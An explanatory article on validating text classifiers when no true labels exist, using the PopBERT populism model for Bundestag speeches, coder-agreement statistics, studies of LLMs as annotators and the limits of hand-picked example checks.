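# Validating a text classifier when no ground truth exists: intuition checks, aggregation and out-of-sample tests

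## What validation means when there is no true answer

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score to text. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam. Social scientists use them to measure, for example, sexism in millions of social media posts or populist rhetoric in years of parliamentary debate, when there is too much text for anyone to read. Some classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. Others are large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems that can classify a text from written instructions alone.

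An email's recipient can usually tell whether a spam filter classified it correctly, but no record exists of a speech's correct populism score. Even two political scientists who know the subject well can disagree about the same sentence. Methodologists call populism a construct, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from what people say and do. Validating a classifier means showing that its scores reflect the construct and not something that tends to accompany it, such as anger or membership of an opposition party.

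### The standard test

When labels exist, researchers usually validate a classifier by splitting a set of human-labeled texts in two, often 80% to 20%. The classifier learns from the larger part and then predicts labels for the smaller part, which it has not seen. The researchers compare these predictions with the human labels, which they treat as the correct answers, or gold labels, for the test.

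As an invented example, suppose the held-out part contains 1,000 sentences. Coders marked 80 of them as attacks on an elite, and the classifier flagged 100.

| | Coders: anti-elitist | Coders: not anti-elitist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are truly positive, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Recall is the share of truly positive sentences that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. For example, a classifier that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.08, which gives an ordinary average of 0.54 but an F1 of 0.15.

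Accuracy, the share of all sentences on which the classifier and coders agree, is 94% in the table, but a program that flagged nothing would get 92%. For this reason, *ValiText* (Birkenmaier, 2024), a guide to validating text measures, warns against accuracy when one label is rare. Its rule of thumb for F1 is that values above 0.8 are usually good and values below 0.5 are usually poor, though it adds that the interpretation depends heavily on the construct.

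All of these numbers measure agreement with the coders. If the classifier flags a sentence that the coders passed over, the table shows an error but not whose it was. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists three possibilities for a mismatch: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. Some of the 40 "false positives" above could be attacks on an elite that tired coders missed. For a construct like populism, many could be sentences with more than one defensible reading.

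### PopBERT

Erhard, Hanke and colleagues (2023) acknowledged facing this difficulty in *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag*. They wanted to measure populist language in German parliamentary speeches, and they started from the political scientist Cas Mudde's definition of populism as a set of ideas that pits a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. This definition gives two core dimensions, anti-elitism and people-centrism, and the language has to be moralising in both. A deputy who tells the finance minister that the deficit forecast is too low has criticised an elite, but the criticism counts as populist only when the deputy casts the minister as bad or the people as wronged.

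Mudde calls populism "thin", meaning that it has little programme of its own and attaches to a fuller ideology. Erhard and colleagues therefore also wanted to know whether a populist sentence drew on a left-wing host ideology, in which the people are the economically deprived, or a right-wing one, in which the people are the native group, threatened by outsiders.

Five political science students spent five and a half months labelling 8,795 sentences with a codebook built on these ideas. The researchers then used the labels to train GBERT, a German version of BERT, a language model that learns general patterns of a language by predicting masked words. The resulting model, PopBERT, scores each sentence from 0 to 1 on anti-elitism, people-centrism, left-wing host ideology and right-wing host ideology. A sentence can score high on several at once. In 2015 a Green deputy told the government that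 society, taxpayers and farmers were paying for its inaction, which Erhard and colleagues read as both an attack on the elite and an appeal to the people. PopBERT doesn't return a single populism score, so anyone who wants one has to decide how to combine the anti-elitism and people-centrism scores.

Erhard and colleagues applied PopBERT to the speeches that deputies of the party groups gave between October 2013 and October 2021. This period covers two parliamentary terms, with the right-wing Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) entering parliament at the start of the second. The corpus contains 32,348 speeches and 1,258,876 sentences, and the hand-labelled set equals about 0.7% of it. Despite those labels, the researchers write that they have "no ground truth in a strict sense".

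### Missing, disputed and borrowed labels

The standard test can fail a researcher in different ways, depending on what has gone wrong with the labels.

A dictionary method counts words from a fixed list, and an LLM needs only an instruction, so both can produce a populism score for every speech in a parliament without anyone having labelled a sentence. Researchers then have no labels to compare the scores with. They can and should label a sample themselves, but if the construct is contested, they will soon face the same problem as Erhard and colleagues.

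Agreement among the five coders who labelled sentences for PopBERT was moderate at best, and the requirement of moralising language caused particular trouble. Discussion did not resolve the disagreements, because all the coders could give reasonable grounds for their judgments. When coders disagree about which words in a sentence are nouns, by contrast, one can normally assume that a right answer exists and that someone has missed it. Erhard and colleagues counted a sentence as positive if at least one coder had marked it, on the view that each trained coder might have noticed a real facet of populism. The more common rule is a majority vote. If one coder out of five marked a sentence as people-centric, a classifier that flags it is right under the first rule and wrong under the second. PopBERT's F1 of about 0.70 for people-centrism therefore depends on the rule chosen, since a different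 rule would have changed both the training data and the labels used to score the classifier.

In the third case, the labels describe the speaker's party rather than the sentence, which is easier to overlook because the labels look excellent on paper. A researcher takes a list of parties that experts regard as populist and labels every sentence from those parties "populist". This produces millions of labels with no hand-coding and no disagreement between coders. But a sentence in which a deputy thanks the chair counts as populist if the deputy belongs to a listed party, and a classifier can get a high F1 by learning each party's favourite topics and phrases. Erhard and colleagues excluded studies of this design from their review of populism classifiers.

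The problem in all of these cases is how the labels relate to the idea they are meant to measure, and a better algorithm would not fix that. Political scientists were thinking about this relation long before they had classifiers.

### From a concept to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. The top level is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. Scholars have treated populism, for example, as an ideology, a style of speaking, a strategy for winning power and a kind of discourse. The second level is the systematized concept, the particular definition a researcher adopts. The third level consists of indicators, meaning any systematic procedures for scoring cases, and the bottom level consists of the resulting scores.

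In this scheme, PopBERT's systematized concept is moralised anti-elitism and people-centrism. Its indicator is the whole procedure that turns a sentence into a number: the codebook, the coders, the rule for merging their labels, the trained model, and the thresholds above which a score counts as a yes. Any of these can introduce error, including the ones that involve no machine learning. A researcher who finds odd scores may also go back and repair the indicator, or even sharpen the definition of the concept.

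On this account, a measurement is valid when researchers can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier deliberately leave the background concept out of that test, which avoids a lot of confusion. For instance, some theorists deny that moral language is a necessary part of populism because they find the notion of morality ill-defined and too broad. Erhard and colleagues disagree. No statistic about PopBERT could settle that dispute, but a theorist who rejects the moral criterion could still accept that PopBERT measures populism as its makers defined it.

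Validation requires a definition of the concept being measured, and often there is none. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 tasks in which researchers had prompted an LLM to measure a social concept. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive but didn't define "offensive". The model will still answer, using whatever sense of the word it learned from its training data, and nobody can check whether the researcher meant the same thing. Putting a full definition in the prompt doesn't always help, and Desai and colleagues cite evidence that detailed definitions sometimes make a model's labels worse. They still want researchers to write the definition down, mainly because without it there is nothing to validate the labels against.

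### Kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". To make the terminology less confusing, they followed research on psychological testing and used "validity" for the overall property, treating the various procedures as different sources of evidence for it. The labels below follow Desai and colleagues, whose scheme is close to current usage. The examples from populism are illustrations.

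Face validity is the most informal kind of validation. The researcher checks whether the output looks plausible to someone who knows the subject, such as whether the highest-scoring sentences read as populist and whether the overall distribution is believable. A classifier that labelled half of all Bundestag sentences as populist, including procedural remarks, would fail this check.

Content validity is the extent to which an instrument covers the whole concept it is meant to measure. PopBERT defines populism as having two dimensions, so a classifier that caught every attack on elites but missed appeals to the people would measure only half of the concept. A single F1 score over all labels can hide this gap, so researchers score each dimension separately and study which kinds of sentences the classifier gets wrong.

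To assess convergent validity, researchers compare the classifier's scores with another accepted measure of the same construct. They might compare a party's average score with its ratings in an expert survey, in which country specialists place parties on numerical scales. Comparing the scores with human coders' labels also tests convergent validity. The standard test on held-out labels therefore compares two fallible measures, even though it can look like a test against the truth.

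Discriminant validity is the extent to which a classifier distinguishes its target concept from neighbouring ones. Populist speeches tend to be negative, and opposition parties give more of them, so a classifier could do quite well by detecting negativity or opposition status. A direct check is to give it harsh criticism of the government that draws no moral contrast between the people and the elite, and see whether the scores stay low.

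The remaining two kinds are predictive validity and hypothesis validity. To assess predictive validity, researchers check whether the scores are related to an external quantity as expected. For example, Bundestag stenographers record interjections, so researchers could check whether high-scoring speeches provoke more of them. To assess hypothesis validity, researchers check whether the scores fit expectations based on established work on the construct. A party that enters government has a reason to stop attacking the people in power, so its anti-elitism score should drop. If it did not, either the expectation or the classifier would be wrong, and the scores alone would not be enough to tell which. A researcher who uses this expectation to validate a classifier also cannot use that classifier to test the expectation.

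Reliability is separate from validity. It is how closely repeated measurements agree, whether by the same coder or a different one. A dictionary is perfectly reliable because the same words always yield the same count, but it consistently miscounts "good" in "not good". LLMs can also be consistent without being correct. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a model score the same consultation documents five times. The runs agreed almost perfectly, but the scores barely correlated with what the same organisations had reported in a survey.

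It is less clear whether a measure can be valid without being reliable. Adcock and Collier describe two positions and do not choose between them. The first is that validity concerns only systematic error, so scores that scatter randomly around the right value are still valid on average. The second is that heavy scatter alone makes a measure invalid. The first position has some appeal for a tool like PopBERT, because its users mostly average over thousands of sentences, and random errors tend to cancel in an average. Systematic errors do not cancel, so a consistent mistake about one party's way of speaking does more damage than a larger amount of random error spread evenly over all parties.

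### How researchers validate in practice

Erhard and colleagues used more of these kinds of evidence than most. After the standard test, they read typical sentences for each dimension and checked whether the predictions made intuitive sense. They ranked individual politicians by their use of populist language, averaged the scores by party, and compared the party averages with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES). They also compared PopBERT's results with an existing dictionary of German populist phrases. Finally, they ran PopBERT on 17 statements that four earlier studies had presented as typical examples of populism. The statements came from Facebook posts and presidential campaign speeches.

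Most of this is evidence of face and convergent validity. There is no separate discriminant check, so the only evidence that PopBERT can tell populism from ordinary opposition criticism comes from the held-out sentences that all five coders left unmarked.

Published work with LLMs usually offers less. For their July 2026 survey, Desai and colleagues collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and late 2025 in leading journals in political science, psychology and general behavioural science. In 27 of these papers, researchers prompted an LLM to produce a quantitative measure of a social concept, for a total of 50 measurement tasks. The researchers compared the model's output with an accepted measure of the same concept, most often human labels, in 38 tasks according to the survey's chart, or 39 according to its text. The researchers reported no validation for 8 tasks, 5 of which were used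 in a paper's main analysis. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind.

The comparisons were often weak. Several papers gave no figure for agreement among the coders whose labels served as the standard. Most researchers who used an off-the-shelf program as the standard, such as the commercial word-counting dictionary LIWC, did not check that it worked for their task. In one case, the human labels covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. If the trait occurs in 2% of posts, a random sample of 50 will contain about one example, which is too few to estimate recall.

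Twenty-seven papers is a small sample, and the survey left out fine-tuned classifiers such as PopBERT. The two coders also worked on separate halves, with one reviewing the other's decisions, so the survey has no independent measure of its reliability. Still, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers and found a similar pattern. A large fraction of them recommended LLMs for labelling without rigorous validation, and only four warned that labelling errors could distort later statistical conclusions.

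Part of the problem is that nobody has agreed on which checks would be sufficient. An earlier review had found that researchers stated what type of evidence a validation step was meant to supply for only 9% of the steps they reported. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) then proposed a framework in *ValiTex*. The framework, since renamed ValiText, calls for three types of evidence. Substantive evidence covers the theory behind the measure, including the definition and the choice of texts. Structural evidence comes from examining the model and its output, for instance by looking for patterns in the errors. External evidence relates the scores to independent information, including human labels. For PopBERT, the codebook would count as substantive evidence and the expert survey as external evidence.

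The practical part is a set of checklists, one for each family of methods. The 2023 version excluded closed commercial models because their owners can change them without notice, making results impossible to reproduce. By November 2024 the tool had a checklist for prompting LLMs, as well as ones for dictionaries, trained classifiers and topic models. Birkenmaier concedes that researchers fill in the checklists about their own work and may interpret the steps in their own favour. Each step has a criterion to limit this, but many of the criteria require only that the researcher has documented the decision.

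## Agreement among human coders and among models

When no correct labels are available, researchers can give several coders the same texts and the same definition, and count how often their labels differ. The disagreement rate sets a minimum on the coders' average error, but a low rate doesn't show that they make few errors. Suppose two coders disagree about 20% of the sentences in a yes-or-no task. If every sentence has a right answer, one of them is wrong about each disputed sentence, so their error rates average at least 10%. If they agree about every sentence, they may both be right throughout, or both be wrong about the same sentences.

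Researchers need more than two coders to tell ordinary mistakes apart from sentences with more than one defensible reading, and language models have made it cheap to add coders.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, the share of texts on which coders give the same label, looks too good when one label is rare. Researchers therefore compare the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect if the same labels fell on the texts at random. The most widely used statistic of this kind in content analysis is Krippendorff's alpha:

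alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha is negative when coders disagree more often than chance would predict. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to require at least 0.80, or at least 0.67 if tentative conclusions are acceptable.

In this invented example, two coders label 100 sentences for a common trait and another 100 for a rare one.

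| | Common trait | Rare trait |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 88 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 50.3% | 13.1% |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The expected disagreement for the rare trait is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 will differ. Fourteen of the labels are "yes", four from the two sentences that both coders marked and ten from the disputed ones, so the probability is 2 × 14/200 × 186/199, or 13.1%. The coders actually disagreed 10% of the time, which is not much better, and alpha is 1 − 10/13.1, or 0.24. Most of their 90% agreement came from sentences that both labeled "no", and they agreed on only two of the 12 sentences that at least one of them marked "yes".

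Alpha is also less stable when the trait is rare. If one coder changes one label so that both coders mark a disputed sentence "yes", alpha rises from 0.24 to 0.35 for the rare trait but only from 0.80 to 0.82 for the common one. A low alpha from 100 texts with few positives is therefore weak evidence of bad coding.

Fleiss' kappa, the statistic used for PopBERT, also compares the coders' agreement with what chance would produce, and it applies when every text has the same number of coders. With thousands of texts, the two statistics give almost identical values.

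### Turning five opinions into one label

PopBERT's five coders each labelled all 8,795 sentences. The table shows their agreement, followed by PopBERT's scores on the 20% of sentences kept for testing. The last column is for a different model, which the PopBERT team trained and tested on majority-vote labels.

| | Marked by at least one coder | All five agree | Fleiss' kappa | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, majority-vote model |
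|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | 3,236 | 65.8% | 0.410 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| People-centrism | 1,608 | 81.8% | 0.244 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Left-wing host ideology | 1,393 | 84.5% | 0.355 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Right-wing host ideology | 773 | 91.6% | 0.364 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Erhard and colleagues describe the kappas as moderate and comparable to those in studies of morality and emotion. That description is generous for people-centrism, because almost every unanimous judgment was a "no". All five coders agreed on 81.8% of the sentences, including the 81.7% (7,187 sentences) that none of them marked as people-centric. Allowing for rounding, all five coders called at most a dozen sentences people-centric.

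The way Erhard and colleagues chose the sentences partly explains this. They used a populism dictionary to find enough likely positives for the first batch, then spent seven more rounds picking sentences that were hard to classify or came from rare categories. This is a sensible way to train a model on a small budget, but the agreement figures and test scores therefore both describe an unusually difficult and populist set. Coders found anti-elitism in 37% of the labelled sentences, whereas PopBERT detects it in 7.4% of the whole corpus, so the precision of 0.81 may not hold for the whole corpus.

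The codebook may also have contributed. The instructions in the online appendix to the PopBERT paper count describing elites as people who have committed mistakes as a form of anti-elitism. But they list "The government has made a mistake" as not populist, because it lacks a moralising undertone, and "The Merkel dictatorship has made a mistake" as populist. A deputy who accuses a minister of a shameful mistake falls somewhere between these examples, and the coders had to decide such cases from a single sentence.

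A sentence is positive if any one of the five coders marked it, so the final labels follow a standard that none of the coders applied. The coders made 2,715 people-centrism marks, an average of 543 each, so a typical coder marked only 34% of the 1,608 sentences that ended up positive. Measured against the final labels, that coder would have perfect precision but an F1 of only about 0.50, compared with 0.71 for PopBERT. For anti-elitism, the F1 scores are about 0.65 for the coder and 0.84 for PopBERT. These higher scores don't make PopBERT a better judge of populism than the coders, because it was trained to predict whether any of the five would mark a sentence as populist, and a single coder's marks don't predict that very well.

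Which sentences count as positive also depends on the number of coders. If one mark is enough and each coder has a 5% chance of marking a borderline sentence, it will be positive 23% of the time with five coders and 40% with ten. Adding coders adds careless marks as well as perceptive ones.

A majority vote would remove many of them, along with most of the positives. The 1,608 people-centric sentences received 2,715 marks in total. Each sentence has at least one, which leaves 1,107 additional marks. A sentence needs two of these to reach a majority of three, so at most 553 sentences could have stayed positive. When Erhard and colleagues trained a model on majority labels, its F1 for people-centrism was 0.38. They attribute the drop to having fewer examples and losing less common but legitimate readings.

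Both explanations are plausible, but the two F1 scores don't show which rule is better, partly because F1 tends to be lower when positives are rarer. A program that flagged every sentence would get an F1 of 0.31 for people-centrism under the any-coder rule and no more than 0.12 under majority voting. The choice has to depend on the research question. The any-coder rule suits a study of how often deputies say things that a trained reader could take as populist, while majority voting suits a study of statements that most trained readers would recognise as populist.

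By comparison, the particular split of the data makes little difference. In their 2023 preprint, Erhard and colleagues trained an earlier version on five different splits, and the standard deviation of F1 ranged from 0.007 to 0.031, depending on the dimension.

### Putting models among the coders

When five people label one concept and disagree, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the readers, the sentences or the codebook. Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean compared several kinds of coder across many concepts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (last revised October 2026).

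Three researchers took 14 published political science studies, chose one concept from each, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's material. They wrote the codebooks from the descriptions in the articles, with help from a language model. All three labelled every text separately, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models received the same instructions. The oldest was Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026. In addition, 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each.

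Agreement among the three students varied widely. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning, in messages that volunteers wrote while playing politicians in a laboratory experiment, and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. One difficulty with the speeches was deciding whether routine thanks and praise for a colleague count as emotive. Rare labels also affected alpha. The students agreed on 90% of texts about commercial issues and 72% of texts about gun control, yet alpha was slightly lower for commercial issues (0.37 against 0.41).

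Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into the seven with an alpha above 0.4 and the seven below it.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and students, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' raw agreement with one student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| The same when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
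| Disagreement among models when the students are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the students are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". The impurity is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

All the models except Mistral 7B agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. They also had trouble with the same texts as the students, which is more informative. If model errors were the main source of disagreement, there would be no particular reason for them to be concentrated in the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules.

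Two specialists on climate security and three on World Bank lending also labelled texts, to check whether the students had known the subjects well enough. Each specialist labelled 20 texts from their own field, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which the models agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, so expertise didn't settle the cases that had divided the models.

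The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. On the 20-text samples, their average alpha with the students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 tasks. Crowd labels have long been used as a standard for testing classifiers, but they look like a poor standard for tasks like these.

If ambiguous rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. The students tested this on one study, which had asked whether American officials' advice during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After they wrote clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with most of the recent models rose too, but Mistral 7B and another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

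This is a big improvement, but it comes from a single study, and the same three people wrote the new rules and then recoded the same texts, so they had probably learned from the first attempt. The crowd workers are a cleaner test because each saw only one codebook, assigned at random. Disagreement among them fell from 0.42 to 0.29 on the Gini measure, although only 10 workers used the old codebook and 12 used the new one. Their raw agreement with the students rose from 60% to 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

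Clearer rules can also raise agreement while reducing validity, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. A codebook requiring coders to mark every sentence containing the word "elite" would be almost as reliable as a dictionary, but it would be a very poor measure of populism.

The comparison between models and people has two acknowledged limits. The students had no training or practice round and never reconciled their interpretations, so a trained team would probably agree more. Rebuilding the codebooks from published articles may also have lost distinctions that the original researchers cared about. A follow-up with three more studies that had detailed codebooks partly addresses this second concern, since the stronger models again agreed with the original coders about as well as people did. For nostalgic rhetoric, for example, GPT-5.5 reached an average alpha of 0.54 with the original coders,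 who had reached 0.56 among themselves.

None of this justifies replacing PopBERT's coders with a prompt, since those coders trained for months and nobody in the Harvard study did. But even after training, their kappa for people-centrism was 0.24, so a researcher who validates a model against one such coder should expect many disagreements in which neither the model nor the coder has made a mistake.

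### Leaving ambiguous texts undecided

Most researchers force each disputed text into a category by vote or discussion. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving these texts uncategorized and calculating how much the final result could change depending on how they were categorized.

Suppose a party's deputies gave 1,000 speeches. Coders find 150 clearly populist, 750 clearly not populist, and 100 that a reasonable person could classify either way. The populist share is 15% (150/1,000) if none of the ambiguous speeches count as populist and 25% (250/1,000) if all of them do, so the researcher reports a range of 15% to 25%.

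The calculation assumes that the labels on the other 900 speeches are correct. If coders missed 50 clearly populist speeches, the true range would be 20% to 30%, and no one could detect the error from the original figures. The width of the range reflects only the ambiguity that coders recognised. Unlike a confidence interval, the range would not narrow with more speeches of the same kind.

These ranges are most useful when they show that a comparison depends on how ambiguous speeches are coded. Suppose another party also has 1,000 speeches, of which 180 are clearly populist and 60 are ambiguous, giving a range of 18% to 24%. A researcher who counted every ambiguous speech as negative would rank this second party as more populist than the first, while one who counted them all as positive would rank it lower. Comparing the full ranges is even less decisive, because they also allow one party's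 ambiguous speeches to count as positive and the other's as negative. That is more pessimistic than any consistent coding rule, but it is a reasonable precaution if coders might treat one party's ambiguous speeches more leniently.

One proposed method for estimating how many texts are ambiguous, when there are too many for people to read, is to run several models on all of them and treat disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. The count is then corrected using a random sample that people have read. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of 1,000 texts. In a random sample of 200, readers find 20 ambiguous texts where the models had flagged 16, a shortfall of 4. Multiplying that by five gives 20 for the full set, which raises the estimate from 80 to 100. In the fuller version, readers also correct the models' wrong labels on unambiguous texts in the sample. The method then no longer assumes that the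 models label every unambiguous text correctly, but it still assumes that the readers' judgments are correct.

Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The study had found that permanent members of the Security Council do so more often than other states, and small island states less often. Nakamura's team reviewed 200 randomly chosen passages out of 4,525 and judged 24 ambiguous. One passage called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning the Security Council, and the concept's definition didn't make clear whether that was enough.

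They then repeated the regression, assigning the ambiguous labels so as to find the lowest and highest possible values of each coefficient. This was possible because, in this kind of regression, each passage's label raises or lowers a coefficient by a known amount. Only 12% of the reviewed passages were in doubt, but choosing different defensible labels for them could even reverse a coefficient's sign. The usual methods, which give every passage one label, produced much narrower estimates. A small reported difference between parties on a concept as disputed as populism may therefore depend on how the ambiguous passages were labeled.

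### Errors that coders and models share

Coders and models may disagree on the same texts because those texts are ambiguous, but this is little evidence that their labels are correct where they all agree. If every coder and every model treats an angry tone as a moral accusation, for example, they will all mislabel angry but purely technical criticism as populist.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence of accuracy when their errors are independent. Suppose two models each label 90% of yes-or-no texts correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about 1% of the texts and agree on 82%. If they make exactly the same errors, they are both wrong about 10% and agree on every text, even though each is still 90% accurate.

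Researchers can measure shared errors directly only on tasks with known answers, and language models share many errors on such tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for 349 models on one large collection of test questions and 71 models on another. Models often chose the same wrong answer, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent this. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection.

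Later work also found that models tend to make the same errors in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

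The findings on legal questions and forecasts suggest that 13 models labelling political speeches provide much less evidence than 13 independent opinions. The figures for identical wrong answers don't transfer, however, because two wrong answers always match in a yes-or-no task. In the Harvard study, majority voting among the models raised their alpha with individual students by 0.07. The vote may have removed random mistakes, but it may also have removed unusual readings and kept the common ones, right or wrong. Running one model repeatedly provides even less evidence. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, changed its label at least once in ten runs on only 2% of the texts that divided the students. In Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's study, repeated runs gave nearly identical results, but these bore little relation to what organisations said in a survey.

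Human coders are a partial safeguard, since people and models learned to interpret text in different ways. But models learned from human writing, and both people and models can arrive at a code through the same surface cues. On the 20 texts where the models agreed most, the students matched the models 96% of the time but matched the specialists only 90% of the time. With so few texts, this difference could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the students and the models made the same layperson's errors.

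Finding such errors requires a person to read texts on which the models agree. The workflow that Nakamura and colleagues recommend directs most of the human effort to texts on which models disagree. This is an efficient way to repair a codebook, but it misses mistakes that all the models make. Only the random samples in their procedure can catch those, and only if the human reader does not make the same mistake.

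## Reading a sample of predictions

The most direct way to look for a classifier's mistakes is to read some of the texts it has labelled and judge whether the labels make sense. This intuition check requires no gold labels, only a reader who knows how the labels are defined. The conclusions it supports depend on how the researcher chose the texts and what the reader knew about them beforehand.

Erhard and colleagues printed nine of PopBERT's predictions in their article and concluded that the predictions "make intuitive sense". They hand-picked three sentences with only anti-elitism, three with only people-centrism and three with both. Each group contains one sentence with no host ideology, one left-wing and one right-wing.

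One sentence says that deregulating the financial markets put dollar signs in speculators' eyes. PopBERT scores it 0.96 for anti-elitism and 0.97 for left-wing ideology. Another is a complaint that a Syrian with four wives and 23 children costs the German taxpayer 400,000 euros a year. It scores 0.90 for people-centrism and 0.71 for right-wing ideology. Most people who had read the codebook would probably accept these labels.

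Other examples are open to dispute. A deputy's promise of concrete policy for people's concrete problems scores 0.90 for people-centrism, although it has no obvious moral content. The codebook excludes a rather similar statement, about getting more people with disabilities into work, for that reason.

### Comparison with a dictionary

Erhard and colleagues also show whether a dictionary by the political scientist Johann Gründl flags each of the nine sentences. Gründl built it for social media posts by politicians in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It contains 238 words and word patterns, and a sentence counts as populist if it matches at least one. Gründl chose the terms partly by reading posts that contained them, and kept those that signalled populism roughly eight times out of ten. Gründl left out "the system" because politicians often used it when talking about pensions or health care.

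The dictionary flags only two of the nine sentences. Thiele's *Pandemic Populism?* reprints all the terms, so we can see why. The dictionary flags the sentence about financial markets because "speculator" is on the list. "Majority of" matches a sentence about class warfare against the majority of taxpayers. Several patterns contain "taxpayer", including "our taxpayers", but none matches the complaint about what a Syrian costs "the German taxpayer".

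These misses illustrate a real weakness of word lists, but the comparison favors PopBERT because PopBERT flagged all nine sentences. The sample therefore excludes any sentence that the dictionary catches and PopBERT misses. A fair test would draw sentences at random from both kinds of disagreement and have someone read them without knowing which method flagged each one.

PopBERT might well do better in such a test. The dictionary includes "majority of", an ordinary phrase in a parliament, and *Kreisen*, which can mean circles or administrative districts, so it probably flags a fair number of routine sentences about local government. When Erhard and colleagues applied the dictionary to whole parties, it ranked the AfD and the left-wing party Die Linke as the most populist, as PopBERT does, but did not separate the other parties. This party-level result does not show which method classifies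 individual sentences better.

### From chosen examples to random ones

Hand-picked examples show that a classifier can be right, but not how often it is. PopBERT flagged about 93,200 sentences for anti-elitism. If only 30% of them were correct, Erhard and colleagues would still have had about 28,000 good examples to choose from. The examples also show readers what the definition means in practice, so that they can object to it.

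The online appendix has a better sample. For each of the four dimensions, Erhard and colleagues drew five sentences at random from each of three score bands: well below the threshold, within 0.15 of it, and well above it. They print all 60 sentences with their scores but do not count how many are right.

Some of these sentences are more revealing than the hand-picked ones. In one, a deputy asks opponents to admit that abolishing military service was a huge mistake. PopBERT flags the sentence as anti-elitist with a score of 0.51, near the threshold, but under the codebook, merely accusing the government of a mistake is not populist.

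Of the five sentences well above the threshold for right-wing ideology, only one clearly fits the definition. It is about immigrants who commit rape and murder. The other four all contain "left-wing" or "socialist", or a German compound with the same meaning. One of them is "Right-wing extremism cannot be fought with left-wing militancy", which scores 0.80. Another accuses an opponent of showing an ugly face that is both nationalist and socialist. Some of these labels may be defensible, because the codebook lists left-wingers among the groups that right-wing populists exclude from the people. But the sentence about the ugly face is hard to read as nativist, since it uses "nationalist" as a criticism.

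It is easy to find a reason for a label after seeing it, and one of the nine hand-picked sentences may be an example. It mocks a minister's "socialist experimental kit" and scores 0.97 for right-wing ideology. Erhard and colleagues explain the score by saying that the sentence criticises asylum policy, but the printed sentence doesn't mention asylum. The explanation may instead be left over from an earlier draft.

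Five sentences are enough to suspect that PopBERT mislabels attacks on the left as right-wing populism, and a researcher could follow up by inspecting the words the model relies on. But five is too few to estimate an error rate. Even if all five labels had been correct, the true share of correct labels in that band could have been as low as about half.

### Why plausible results are not enough

An intuition check provides evidence of face validity, which *Validating Wordscores* (Bruinsma and Gemenis, 2017) describes as necessary but not sufficient for good measurement. The paper evaluates Wordscores, a program that estimates parties' political positions from the words in their manifestos. The researcher supplies reference texts with known positions, and the program scores each word by how often it occurs in each of them. It then places a new text by averaging the scores of its words.

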